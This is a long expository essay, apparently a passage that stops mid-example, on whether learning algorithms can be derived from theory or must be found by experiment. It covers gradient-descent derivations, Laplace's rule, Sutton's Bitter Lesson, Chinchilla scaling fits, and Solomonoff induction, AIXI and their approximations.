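# Can Learning Algorithms Be Derived from a Theory of Intelligence, or Must They Be Found by Experiment?

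## What it would mean to derive a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm is the full procedure that turns data into a predictor or an agent. Most of the prominent AI systems of the past decade were built with deep learning, a family of such procedures in which a computer adjusts the numerical weights of a large neural network until its outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers settled most of the details by trying variants and keeping the ones that performed best. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want to change this. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they concede that today's training methods were "discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles".

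Researchers have long disagreed about whether learning algorithms must still be found by experiment. Some think better algorithms could be deduced from a theory of intelligence, meaning a general statement of what an ideal learner or agent does. Others expect general methods, more computation and more experiments to keep producing better results. Opening *The Road to Intelligence* (2014), a panel discussion held by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, Tomaso Poggio asked whether understanding intelligence requires a theory, or whether it is enough for some hackers to get deep networks working well with no idea what is going on inside.

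### The parts of a learning system

Simon and colleagues break a deep learning system into four parts. The architecture is a formula f(x; θ), a chain of simple operations that turns an input x into an output; θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training may alter. The data are pairs of inputs and desired outputs from a source that nobody can write down exactly. The objective, or loss, L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on those data. The update rule changes the weights so as to bring the loss down, and in deep learning it is nearly always some variant of gradient descent:

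θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and the learning rate η sets how far they move. For a single weight with loss (θ − 3)², the gradient at θ = 0 is −6. With η = 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.6, then to 1.08, and gradually approaches 3. With η = 1.1, it jumps to 6.6, which is further from 3 than where it started, and each later step lands further away still.

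The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training. So are the batch size (how many examples go into each estimate of the gradient), the momentum (how much of earlier steps carries over into the next), the spread of the random starting weights, and the width and depth of the network. A line of algebra shows that any η between 0 and 1 works for the toy loss above, but there is no such calculation for a network with billions of weights, so engineers tune these settings by trial and error. Adriano Barra, a theoretical physicist at the University of Salento, told Karen Emslie of Communications of the ACM that researchers try some number of neurons in the first layer, ask how much larger the second should be, and keep adjusting until the network works. He thinks this wastes a great deal of electricity.

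### Three things called theory

People who argue about whether AI needs a theory can easily misunderstand one another, because "theory" refers to at least three kinds of work.

One is an account of what an ideal learner does with its data, whether or not any machine could do it. Examples range in scale from Laplace's rule for coin tosses, worked through below, to Solomonoff induction, which averages over all programs consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. A derivation would naturally begin with such an account, since it defines what the algorithm should aim for.

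Classical learning theory offers guarantees instead. Suppose a learner chooses among N candidate predictors, one of which is perfect, and picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on m random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples is at most ε, provided that m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. This result is rigorous but nearly useless for neural networks. A network whose weights take up a million bits, tiny by current standards, has 2^1,000,000 possible settings, and for a 1% error rate the formula gives about 69 million examples. Real networks need far fewer examples than such bounds imply. Simon and colleagues write that they optimise and generalise better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain.

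The remaining kind takes the network and its training procedure as given and predicts the results of training, such as how far the loss will fall as the network grows. Simon and colleagues call their physics-like version of this "learning mechanics". A good theory of training could save a lot of tuning without specifying what an ideal learner is.

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, divided the field differently when he spoke to Emslie. He wanted a definitional theory of what makes a system intelligent, a design theory of which mechanisms produce such a system, and a theory of how it survives in a dangerous and open world. In his view, the field had some of the definitional and design theories but no theory of survival. In his terms, deriving a learning algorithm means arguing from a definition to a design.

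### From a principle to an update rule

The argument goes from a principle to an objective that expresses it mathematically, then through one or more approximations to an update rule, which is tested. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola, Gershman and Rajan, 2025) gives a short example that ends with gradient descent.

Their principle is that a learner should change its weights so as to lower the loss as much as possible, without stepping so far that its local picture of the loss stops being accurate. As an objective, this means choosing the change Δθ that minimises

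J(Δθ) = ‖Δθ‖²/(2η) + L(θ + Δθ)

where the first term is a charge for long steps. The approximation replaces L(θ + Δθ) with its straight-line estimate, L(θ) + ∇L·Δθ. Setting the derivative of J to zero then gives Δθ/η + ∇L = 0, so Δθ = −η∇L, which is gradient descent.

Every stage of the derivation involves a choice. The principle considers only one step ahead. When Vastola and colleagues let the learner plan its whole future path, momentum appears, but it fades if the learner discounts the future heavily. The objective measures the length of a step by Euclidean distance. Replacing that with another measure of distance, G, gives −ηG⁻¹∇L, a method statisticians already use called natural gradient descent. The approximation is also a choice. Keeping the curvature of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives, H) gives the step −(I/η + H)⁻¹∇L, which approaches Newton's method as η becomes large.

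The derivation involves more choices when the learner has to estimate the loss from noisy batches of data. To derive Adam, a popular optimiser that scales each weight's step by how variable its recent gradients were, Vastola and colleagues assume that slopes and curvatures drift back towards zero without new observations. They also treat two related measurements as independent, which they call a crude simplification. Finally, the experimenter chooses the networks, datasets and rival algorithms for the test.

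The derivation does not determine which of these options to use or what value η should take. In *Subjective functions* (2025), Gershman questions its starting point as well, asking whether any single "ultimate" objective covers all intelligence. Even reproductive fitness, which arguably produced every biological mind, has in his view been of little practical help in explaining how intelligent behaviour works.

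### A derivation with numbers

In a much older problem, the prediction can be derived from principle without approximation. A coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads, and has landed heads k times in n tosses. The problem is to find the probability of heads on the next toss.

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1814) gave two principles that textbooks now combine and call Bayesian inference. A reasoner weights each possible cause by how probable it makes the observed events, then averages the predictions of all the causes using those weights. Laplace also needed a prior, the probabilities that the reasoner gives to the causes before seeing any data. When the chance of an event was unknown, he assumed that every value from zero to one was equally likely.

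Suppose the coin has given 7 heads in 10 tosses. A coin with chance θ produces a particular sequence of 7 heads and 3 tails with probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Since the prior is flat, the weight on each θ is this probability divided by its integral from 0 to 1, which is 1/1320. Under each hypothesis, the next toss is heads with probability θ, so the weighted average of these probabilities is the integral of θ⁸(1 − θ)³, which is 1/1980, divided by 1/1320. The probability of heads on the next toss is therefore 1320/1980, or 8/12.

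The same steps give (k + 1)/(n + 2) for any k and n. The observed frequency was 7/10, and the rule's estimate is a little closer to one half, as if the observer had seen one head and one tail before the game began. Laplace applied the version for unbroken runs, (n + 1)/(n + 2), to 1,826,213 days of recorded sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one on the next. He added that the odds are far higher for anyone who knows what governs the days and seasons.

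Laplace's rule is also a learning algorithm in miniature. Call the current estimate p, and let x be 1 if the next toss is heads and 0 if it is tails. A little rearranging gives

p(new) = p + (x − p)/(n + 3)

so an eleventh toss that lands heads takes 8/12 to 9/13. This is gradient descent on the squared error ½(x − p)², with a learning rate of 1/(n + 3). Here the derivation supplies the whole schedule by which the steps shrink, and nobody has to tune it. People who hope to derive learning algorithms would like the same thing on a much larger scale.

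The prior is still a free choice. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that the rule follows from assuming approximate ignorance and cannot justify that assumption. The Jeffreys prior, another respectable way to represent ignorance, gives (k + ½)/(n + 1). For 7 heads in 10 tosses, that is 7.5/11, or about 0.68, compared with Laplace's 0.67. For 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, both rules give estimates within 0.0005 of 0.7. The prior matters when data are scarce compared with the number of things to learn.

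### What a language model breaks

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Laplace's rule extends directly to this task if we count how often each word has followed the current one and add one to every count. The derivation is still valid, but its assumptions fit language badly. Unlike a coin, whose two outcomes both soon turn up, a vocabulary has thousands of words, most of which never follow a given word, so a flat prior assigns a great deal of probability to word pairs that do not occur. In a standard teaching example, a collection of restaurant queries with 1,446 distinct words, adding one to each count cuts the estimated probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26.

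One could add a number smaller than one. The University of Notre Dame's lecture notes *Language Modeling* (2016) list theoretical justifications for several values, then advise students that "you just have to try different values and see what works best". So even in this small derivation, the value has to be chosen by experiment when the method is applied to language.

The other assumptions also fail for text. Coin tosses are independent given the coin's bias, so their order doesn't matter, but much of a sentence's meaning depends on the order of its words. Long stretches of text rarely recur, so most contexts have no earlier counts to add to. The hypotheses are all the possible settings of billions of weights, rather than numbers between 0 and 1, and no one can compute the integral over them.

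A network trained by other means could still end up behaving like Laplace's learner, and two groups have tested this by having language models predict coin tosses. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tried favoured heads before seeing any tosses. Models without instruction training mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different figure. Showing the models actual tosses moved their predictions in the right direction. But when the researchers switched the coin from 75% heads to 25% halfway through 100 tosses, the models' predictions did not match Laplace's updating. A version that multiplies all the old counts by a factor γ below 1 before each new toss fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly.

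In that version, the order of the observations matters, and the learning rate levels off at 1 − γ instead of falling towards zero. This is sensible if coins can change, as this one did. But researchers now have to measure a quantity that Laplace's assumptions fixed in advance, and Gupta and colleagues fitted γ separately for each model.

They attribute most of the remaining error to bad priors and think the updating itself is broadly sound. Later results make that harder to accept. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) scored seven models against (k + 1)/(n + 2) over runs of 100 tosses. The smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1. A bad prior should have had little effect after that many tosses. Both studies used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so these particular errors may not carry over to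 the strongest current systems.

### Three tests for a claimed derivation

The chain involves so many free choices that someone who already knows the answer can usually find a set that leads to it. Three tests help show how much a derivation itself contributed.

One test of a derivation is whether it fixes the algorithm's details before any experiment. Once Laplace had chosen his prior, and before anyone tossed a coin, his rule determined every step size and the estimate that seven heads in ten tosses would give, 8/12. The derivation of gradient descent doesn't determine the learning rate, the architecture or the data.

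One test of a derivation is whether it produces anything new. Vastola and colleagues mostly recover methods already in use, by showing that their principle implies them. This is useful because it reveals the assumptions under which a familiar method is the best one, but it is weak evidence for the principle. Guo (2025), in *Physics of Learning*, also derives Adam, along with Bellman's equation from reinforcement learning, from the least-action principles of physics, so we cannot tell from Adam's success which starting point is right. Vastola and colleagues do derive one unfamiliar rule, a "ballistic" update proportional to H^(−1/2)∇L, which falls between gradient descent and Newton's method.

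In its exact form, the ballistic rule needs the square root of a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which means a trillion entries for a million weights. Vastola and colleagues therefore tested a heuristic version modeled on Adam instead of the exact rule. They used it to train one small network on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and another on small photographs (CIFAR-10). It generally beat plain stochastic gradient descent and did about as well as Adam or worse. They acknowledge that their definition of an optimal rule leaves out memory and computation, which matter a great deal in training large networks.

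Researchers have taken five broad positions on whether derivation can do better than this. The first is that general methods, computation and trial and error will keep outperforming it. The second is that researchers should define the ideal learner and then approximate it. The third is that learning follows from Bayesian inference and the minimisation of free energy. The fourth is that the design of networks follows from principles of good representation. The fifth is that the theory worth having is one of the training process.

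## The case for general methods, computation and trial

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument for letting machines work out solutions themselves. In it, Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to exploit more computation had been the most effective "by a large margin".

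His explanation starts with the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan a project as if computing power will stay the same, in which case almost the only way to improve a method is to build in what people already know about the problem. But computers keep improving. If their power doubles every 18 months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years, and a method that can use the extra power overtakes one that relies on its designers' knowledge.

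### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 a computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by searching through huge numbers of possible sequences of moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode what strong players understand about the game, and Sutton recalls that they "were not good losers". They complained that brute force was not a general strategy and that people didn't play that way.

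Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting special features of the game. The programs that succeeded combined search with a value function, which estimates how good each position is. They learned this function by playing against themselves. An essay published by Econlib in 2026 treats the later program AlphaZero as a clean natural experiment, because it learned both chess and Go without being taught human openings or strategy and surpassed systems built on human expertise.

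Sutton's example from speech recognition is a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states and estimate the probabilities statistically. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades statistics and computation came to dominate language processing as well.

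In computer vision, early programs searched for edges, for tube-like solids called generalised cylinders, or for hand-designed descriptions of image patches. Sutton wrote that modern neural networks used none of these, only "the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

The word "only" understates how much knowledge is built into these networks. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect an ear in one corner can detect it in the others. Designers built in this knowledge about space, yet the same essay lists space and symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. The vision case is good evidence that less built-in knowledge can work better than more, but weaker evidence that having none is best.

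Four cases picked by an advocate also can't establish a law, and Sutton doesn't claim one. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* whether the lesson would still hold after human-level AI arrived, he called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not apply to the next 70 years.

### What the essay opposes

Sutton argues against building knowledge of a domain into AI systems. He thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because they reflect an endlessly complex world, so researchers will never finish writing them down. He says designers should instead build in only "meta-methods", methods that find and capture this complexity on their own. He names two that seem to scale without limit, search and learning.

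A theory of learning differs from knowledge of a domain in that a method like Bayesian inference applies to chess, speech and coin tosses alike, while a table of openings applies only to chess. Nothing in Sutton's essay counts against deriving better meta-methods from a theory of learning. But theory and domain knowledge are hard to separate when a derivation needs assumptions about the data. Laplace's flat prior, for instance, is both a general way of expressing ignorance and a claim about coins. Someone who follows Sutton would want to know whether such an assumption still helps with a thousand times more data and computing power.

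Many people have taken a cruder message from the essay. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, the language researcher Anna Rogers (2026) separates two readings. The "soft" reading is that approaches based on human knowledge have historically lost to those based on computation, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. She doubts that many language researchers are seriously committed to the hard reading, and Sutton isn't either. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that "you need fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. He added that prior knowledge and learning should in principle work together, but he thinks they conflict in practice because people who are fond of existing knowledge want it to win.

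### Sutton's own search for principles

Sutton writes on his University of Alberta faculty page, *Rich Sutton, PhD*, that he is seeking "general computational principles underlying what we mean by intelligence and goal-directed behavior". *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes a long-term plan "oriented toward basic understanding of computational intelligence". In July 2026 Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. The Next Web, in *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*, quotes him as saying that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", which suggests he does not think scale alone is enough.

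The lab's programme even begins with a small piece of theory, which Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents just as complex. An agent can therefore hold only a rough approximation of the world, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep learning for as long as it operates. According to Sutton, today's language models don't meet this requirement because their weights stay fixed while people use them.

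Learning continually from one example at a time is hard because noise can't be averaged out over a batch, and one badly sized step can damage what the network has already learned. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues including Sutton, addresses this problem by deriving the learning rate. The method first sets how much the network's output should change, then solves for the learning rate that will approximately produce that change.

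Suppose a predictor multiplies two input features, 3 and 4, by two weights and adds the results, and its prediction comes out 10 too low. The designer wants each update to remove half the error, so the prediction should rise by 5. The usual update adds α × 10 × (3, 4) to the weights, where α is the learning rate. This raises the prediction by α × 10 × (3² + 4²), or 250α, so α must be 0.02. If the same features later arrive ten times larger, as 30 and 40, a fixed rate of 0.02 would raise the prediction by 500. The derived rule cuts the rate to 0.0002 and still raises it by 5. In general,

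α = η/‖∇V‖²

where V is the prediction, ∇V is its gradient with respect to the weights, and η is the fraction of the error to remove.

In the linear case, this recovers normalised least mean squares, a rule engineers have had since 1967. Sharifnassab and colleagues extend the principle to deep networks, to credit for earlier predictions and to the choice of actions, and they report that the resulting algorithms often match methods that store and replay old data. But somebody still has to pick η, and the deep versions also use conservative approximations and a scaling trick from an existing optimiser. Because the rate now depends on the sampled action, it can also shift which actions the agent favours, although the group saw no harm from this in its experiments.

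Other parts of Oak Lab's plan rely less on deduction. An algorithm called IDBD gives each weight its own step size, raising it when successive corrections to that weight go in the same direction and lowering it when they go in opposite directions. The Next Web reports that in the lab's tests, a new version for neural networks learned the real pattern, while ordinary gradient descent fit the noise. Another algorithm, continual backprop, uses trial and error inside the network: it keeps adding new units with random weights, and training determines which are useful. *The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's abstract for the NeurIPS conference, describes his wider design, in which an agent constructs features, sets itself subtasks based on them, learns how to carry out each subtask, learns a model of the results, and plans with that model.

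None of this has yet produced a rival to the leading language models. Javed told Sequoia Capital that results would almost certainly get worse before they got better. The lab's goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. He conceded that with current technology, just storing that many parameters would probably take more than 20 watts.

### How engineers choose by experiment

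Large laboratories can't wait for a finished theory, so they test changes systematically. An engineer proposes a change, perhaps a new activation function or a different mix of training text. The team then runs an ablation, training small models with and without the change while holding everything else fixed. If the change helps, the team repeats the comparison at several model sizes, fits a curve to the results, and extends the curve to the size it intends to build. It commits to the large training run only after these tests.

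Testing at several sizes matters because the ranking of designs can change with size. Suppose one design has an avoidable error of 406/N^0.34, where N is the number of parameters, and another has 330/N^0.33. At 100 million parameters, the second design has the lower error, 0.756 compared with 0.774. The curves cross at about a billion parameters, and at 100 billion the first design has the lower error, 0.074 compared with 0.077. A team that tested only small models would therefore choose the wrong design for a large one.

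For language models the usual curve has two variables:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word), N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Engineers fit all five constants to the results of finished training runs, although some theorists are trying to derive the exponents.

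Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known fit in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so for a similar price DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula then gives

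1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937

The typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.6% to 14.4%. DeepMind built this model, Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), recovered the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published curve fitted them poorly. Their own fit has E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. It barely changes the predicted losses for Chinchilla and Gopher, which become 1.97 and 2.00, but it greatly changes the recommended model size and amount of training data. With the published coefficients, as rounded in print, the best use of Chinchilla's budget is a model of about 32 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. With the new ones, it is about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens,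 or 18 tokens per parameter. This is very close to what DeepMind built, because DeepMind had two other estimates that favoured a larger model than its published curve did.

Laboratories still work this way, though they no longer treat about 20 tokens per parameter as a target. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes fitting a curve to small runs and extending it to a budget 3,800 times that of the largest. The best model size for that budget, according to the curve, was 402 billion parameters, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion. Yet it also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on some 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The formula covers only the compute used in training, but a small model also takes less compute each time somebody uses it. The formula has no term for the reinforcement learning that laboratories now add after this stage, either.

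### Whose knowledge scales?

Rogers's main objection starts from the data term in the formula. On the revised fit, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of about 1.89, compared with 1.82 if the data were also unlimited. More computation can't close that gap without more text, and people wrote the text used for training. Rogers argues that language models succeed through the scale of human data as well as computation, and that scaling has made researchers more dependent on handcrafted knowledge.

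Rogers thinks the essay's opening examples misled its readers. A chess program can generate any number of games, choose which positions to study, and get equally reliable information from each. But someone has to write the text that a language model learns from, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Synthetic text still depends on people, because the model that generates it learned from them. In her slides on the essay, Rogers grants that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a summary, for example, but not supply new facts to put in it.

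Her strongest evidence is data ablation, in which engineers select training text to raise scores on chosen benchmarks. In her view, engineers once wrote hundreds of patterns by hand and now sample hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. A weaker example is that OpenAI had exclusive access to the data of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath when it reported its results. She takes this as a sign that task-specific human knowledge is still the best strategy, but she also notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

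Language models are consistent with the wording of Sutton's essay. He warned against researchers writing their own understanding into the machine, and a model that extracts grammar from a trillion words does what he recommended. Sutton doesn't rely on this argument, though. He told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they made enormous scaling possible but the finite supply of human text will eventually hold them back. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

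Sutton and Rogers largely agree about the problem but disagree about the solution. Rogers thinks the dependence is permanent wherever human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model, and she wants learning methods that can credit and reward the people who supply that knowledge. She also points out that learning from the real world has drawbacks. If a company let its customer-service chatbot learn on the job, its customers would suffer from the chatbot's errors.

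Patel proposed a compromise in which a model first learns from text and then builds on that by learning from experience. He cited the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of a step can be computed, while the consequences of an action in the world have to be learned. He granted that starting from human knowledge isn't necessarily bad, but said that in practice it always had been, because people get locked into that approach.

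Rogers's position is strongest for subjects such as current slang or last month's court rulings, where people are the only source. Javed accepts that an agent's experience should include exposure to human culture, and an agent that learns from experience would also depend on people for those subjects. Rogers's position is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check many of the answers. Text may be a starting point in those fields, with later learning going beyond it.

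### What trial cannot supply

Even if Sutton is right about which methods win, experiments leave out some things that he and the engineers both want, including explanations. The fitted curve gives an exponent of about 0.35 for model size, but not the reason it isn't 0.2 or 0.5. Sutton told Patel that language models are "not a good way to do science" because nobody really knows what was in their training data, which makes it impossible to tell whether a correct answer reflects good generalisation. When a network does generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers fiddled with it until it did.

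Without knowing why a result holds, it is hard to know where it will stop holding. Meta's extrapolation was accurate enough to guide one very large run, but that success doesn't show where the curve bends. The curve also describes only an average. Econlib summarises a 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which greater scale raises average quality but surprising local failures persist, so a system may handle most contract reviews very well and then give a wrong answer in confident terms about a routine clause. Rogers attributes the same problem to the statistics of language. A few patterns are so common that almost any large sample will cover them, but many more are rare, and engineers don't know which of those a model has missed, so they fix each failure as it turns up.

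The remaining difficulty is that the largest training runs, unlike small experiments, are too expensive to repeat, so the most expensive decision gets the least direct testing. DeepMind's faulty fit allows a rough estimate of how much computation an error can waste. The revised curve implies that if the company had followed the faulty fit and trained the 32-billion-parameter model, it would have reached a loss attainable with a fifth less computation. Outsiders discovered the mistake two years later by reading the points off a chart.

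## The case for defining the ideal learner and approximating it

Another way to cut down on expensive trial and error is to define a perfect learner, then look for a procedure that approximates it and can run on a real computer. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in 1964. Around 2000, Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an agent that acts as well as predicts. Both definitions are short and exact, but no computer can carry out either one, so the case for this approach depends on which of their strengths an approximation keeps.

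### Weighing programs by their length

Laplace's reasoner had one hypothesis for each possible bias of a coin, while Solomonoff's has one for each program that a fixed universal computer (one that can imitate any other) can run. Each program is a string of bits, and a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), the chance that ℓ fair coin flips would spell it out.

The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the standard proof, which assigns each program of ℓ bits an interval of length 2^(−ℓ) between 0 and 1. Two intervals overlap only if one program begins with the other.

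Having seen a string of symbols x, the predictor adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

It then assigns probability M(xa)/M(x) to a being the next symbol. This is Bayesian inference with a prior that favours short programs. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights.

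Suppose the computer had only three programs:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 111111… |
| 10 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 101010… |
| 110 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 110110… |

Suppose program 110 generates the data. All three programs predict that the first symbol is 1, so seeing a 1 doesn't change their relative weights. For the second symbol, programs 0 and 110 predict another 1. They hold 5/8 of a total weight of 7/8, so the probability of a 1 is 5/7. The second symbol is 1, which rules out program 10. For the third symbol, program 0 outweighs program 110 by four to one, so the predictor gives another 1 a probability of 4/5. The third symbol is 0, which leaves only program 110, and every prediction from then on is certain and correct.

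### A limit on the total error

The predictor gave the symbols that actually came probabilities of 1, 5/7, 1/5, and then 1 for every later symbol. Their product is 1/7, which is program 110's share of the starting weight. With any number of programs, the product equals the true program's starting share, because the intermediate weights cancel. The total surprise therefore depends only on that share. Here it is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, slightly less than the program's length of 3 bits.

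The full version also covers random sources, such as a biased coin. Call the true source μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. This length is the source's Kolmogorov complexity. The predictor's total expected surprise, beyond what μ itself would suffer, is at most K(μ) bits. A standard inequality turns this into a bound on squared error, which Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give as

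total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The left side adds up the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, over all symbols and all time. In the toy example, the sum is 1.44 and the bound is 2.08. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the sum stays below about 693 no matter how many symbols the observer sees, so the errors must approach zero.

This result is attractive because it assumes so little. Solomonoff's bound holds for any source that some program could compute, whereas Laplace's rule required independent tosses of an unchanging coin. However, the exact value of K(μ) depends on the choice of universal computer.

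### From prediction to action

AIXI uses the same weights to choose actions. At each step t it takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, which includes a reward r_t. If the agent plans up to step m, its choice is

a_t = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the maxima run over the actions from a_t to a_m, and the sums between them run over the percepts from e_t to e_m. The last sum covers every program q that would have produced exactly those percepts in response to those actions. It is easiest to read from the right. The agent weighs each possible future by the programs that would produce it and multiplies by the total reward. Then it works backwards, averaging over what the world might do and picking the best action at each point.

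A small example shows why this agent explores without a special rule for exploration. Suppose the left lever always pays 0.6. The agent's remaining programs give a probability of 1/3 that the right lever always pays 1, and 2/3 that it always pays nothing. With one round left, the right lever's expected payoff is only 1/3, so the agent pulls the left. With ten rounds left, pulling only the left lever would earn 6. If the agent tries the right lever first and it pays, the agent keeps pulling it and earns 10. If it pays nothing, the agent switches to the left lever and earns 5.4 from the nine remaining pulls. The average is 6.93, so the agent tries the right lever. In this example, trying it has the higher expected payoff whenever more than three rounds remain.

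Two times out of three, though, the experiment loses 0.6. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only on average. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this weighted average into a numerical measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

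AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable hypotheses and is itself uncomputable. For the same reason, it can't model another agent of its kind. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) try to fix this with agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts, which lets similar agents form consistent predictions about one another. These agents are still idealised, since they also start from Solomonoff's weights.

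### Why no computer can run either one

No program can compute Solomonoff's probabilities. If one existed, someone could add a few lines to make a second program that computes the probability of each next symbol and then prints the less likely one. Solomonoff's predictions would be badly wrong at every step of this sequence, so their total error would be infinite. But their total error is finite on any sequence that a program can produce, so the first program cannot exist.

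The practical obstacle is that some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards the true value, but nobody can tell how large the remaining error is. AIXI has the same problem and must also search through possible futures. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering about a trillion futures.

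The argument about the contrary program applies to any predictor that a computer can run, because somebody who knows the predictor's code can always write a sequence that defeats it. Every usable approximation must therefore give up some of the sources that Solomonoff's predictor could learn, and designers have to choose which ones.

### Five approximations and their prices

Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, uses the same weights to solve problems rather than to make predictions. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The search runs all programs side by side, gives each program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computing time, and checks their outputs. If a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in t steps, the search will solve it in roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. No other method can beat that by more than a constant factor,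 but for a program of just 50 bits, about as much information as six typed letters, the constant is around a million billion.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, penalises slow programs as well as long ones. In one version, a program's weight is 2^(−ℓ) divided by its running time, where ℓ is its length in bits, so running for a million steps lowers the weight about as much as 20 extra bits of length. Very slow programs then contribute so little that one can ignore them, which makes the predictions computable. The speed prior is a poor choice for patterns that are short to describe but slow to compute. Genewein and colleagues still consider agents built on it impractical.

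Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and two co-authors published in 1995 as a method of data compression, gives up far more and is fast. It assumes that the next bit depends only on the last few, up to some maximum number D. A tree says how many of them matter in each situation, and each end point of the tree has its own biased coin. The method then averages over every tree of depth D or less. There are 458,330 such trees at depth five, but it never has to list them. For each context s it computes

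P(s) = ½ P_coin(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s)

The first term covers the case where the bits before s make no difference, so a single coin explains everything that followed s. The second covers the case where they do, and splits the data by the bit just before s. P_coin uses the Jeffreys rule from the coin example, (k + ½)/(n + 1).

Take the sequence 101010, with an imaginary 0 before it, and let D be 1. A single coin would produce this sequence with probability 5/1024. If the previous bit matters, there are two coins, one used after a 0 and the other after a 1. The first has given three 1s and the second three 0s, each with probability 5/16. Together, the two coins would produce the sequence with probability 25/256, which is 20 times the single coin's probability. After six bits, the method therefore gives odds of 20 to 1 that the previous bit matters, and a probability of 6/7 that the next bit is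 a 1.

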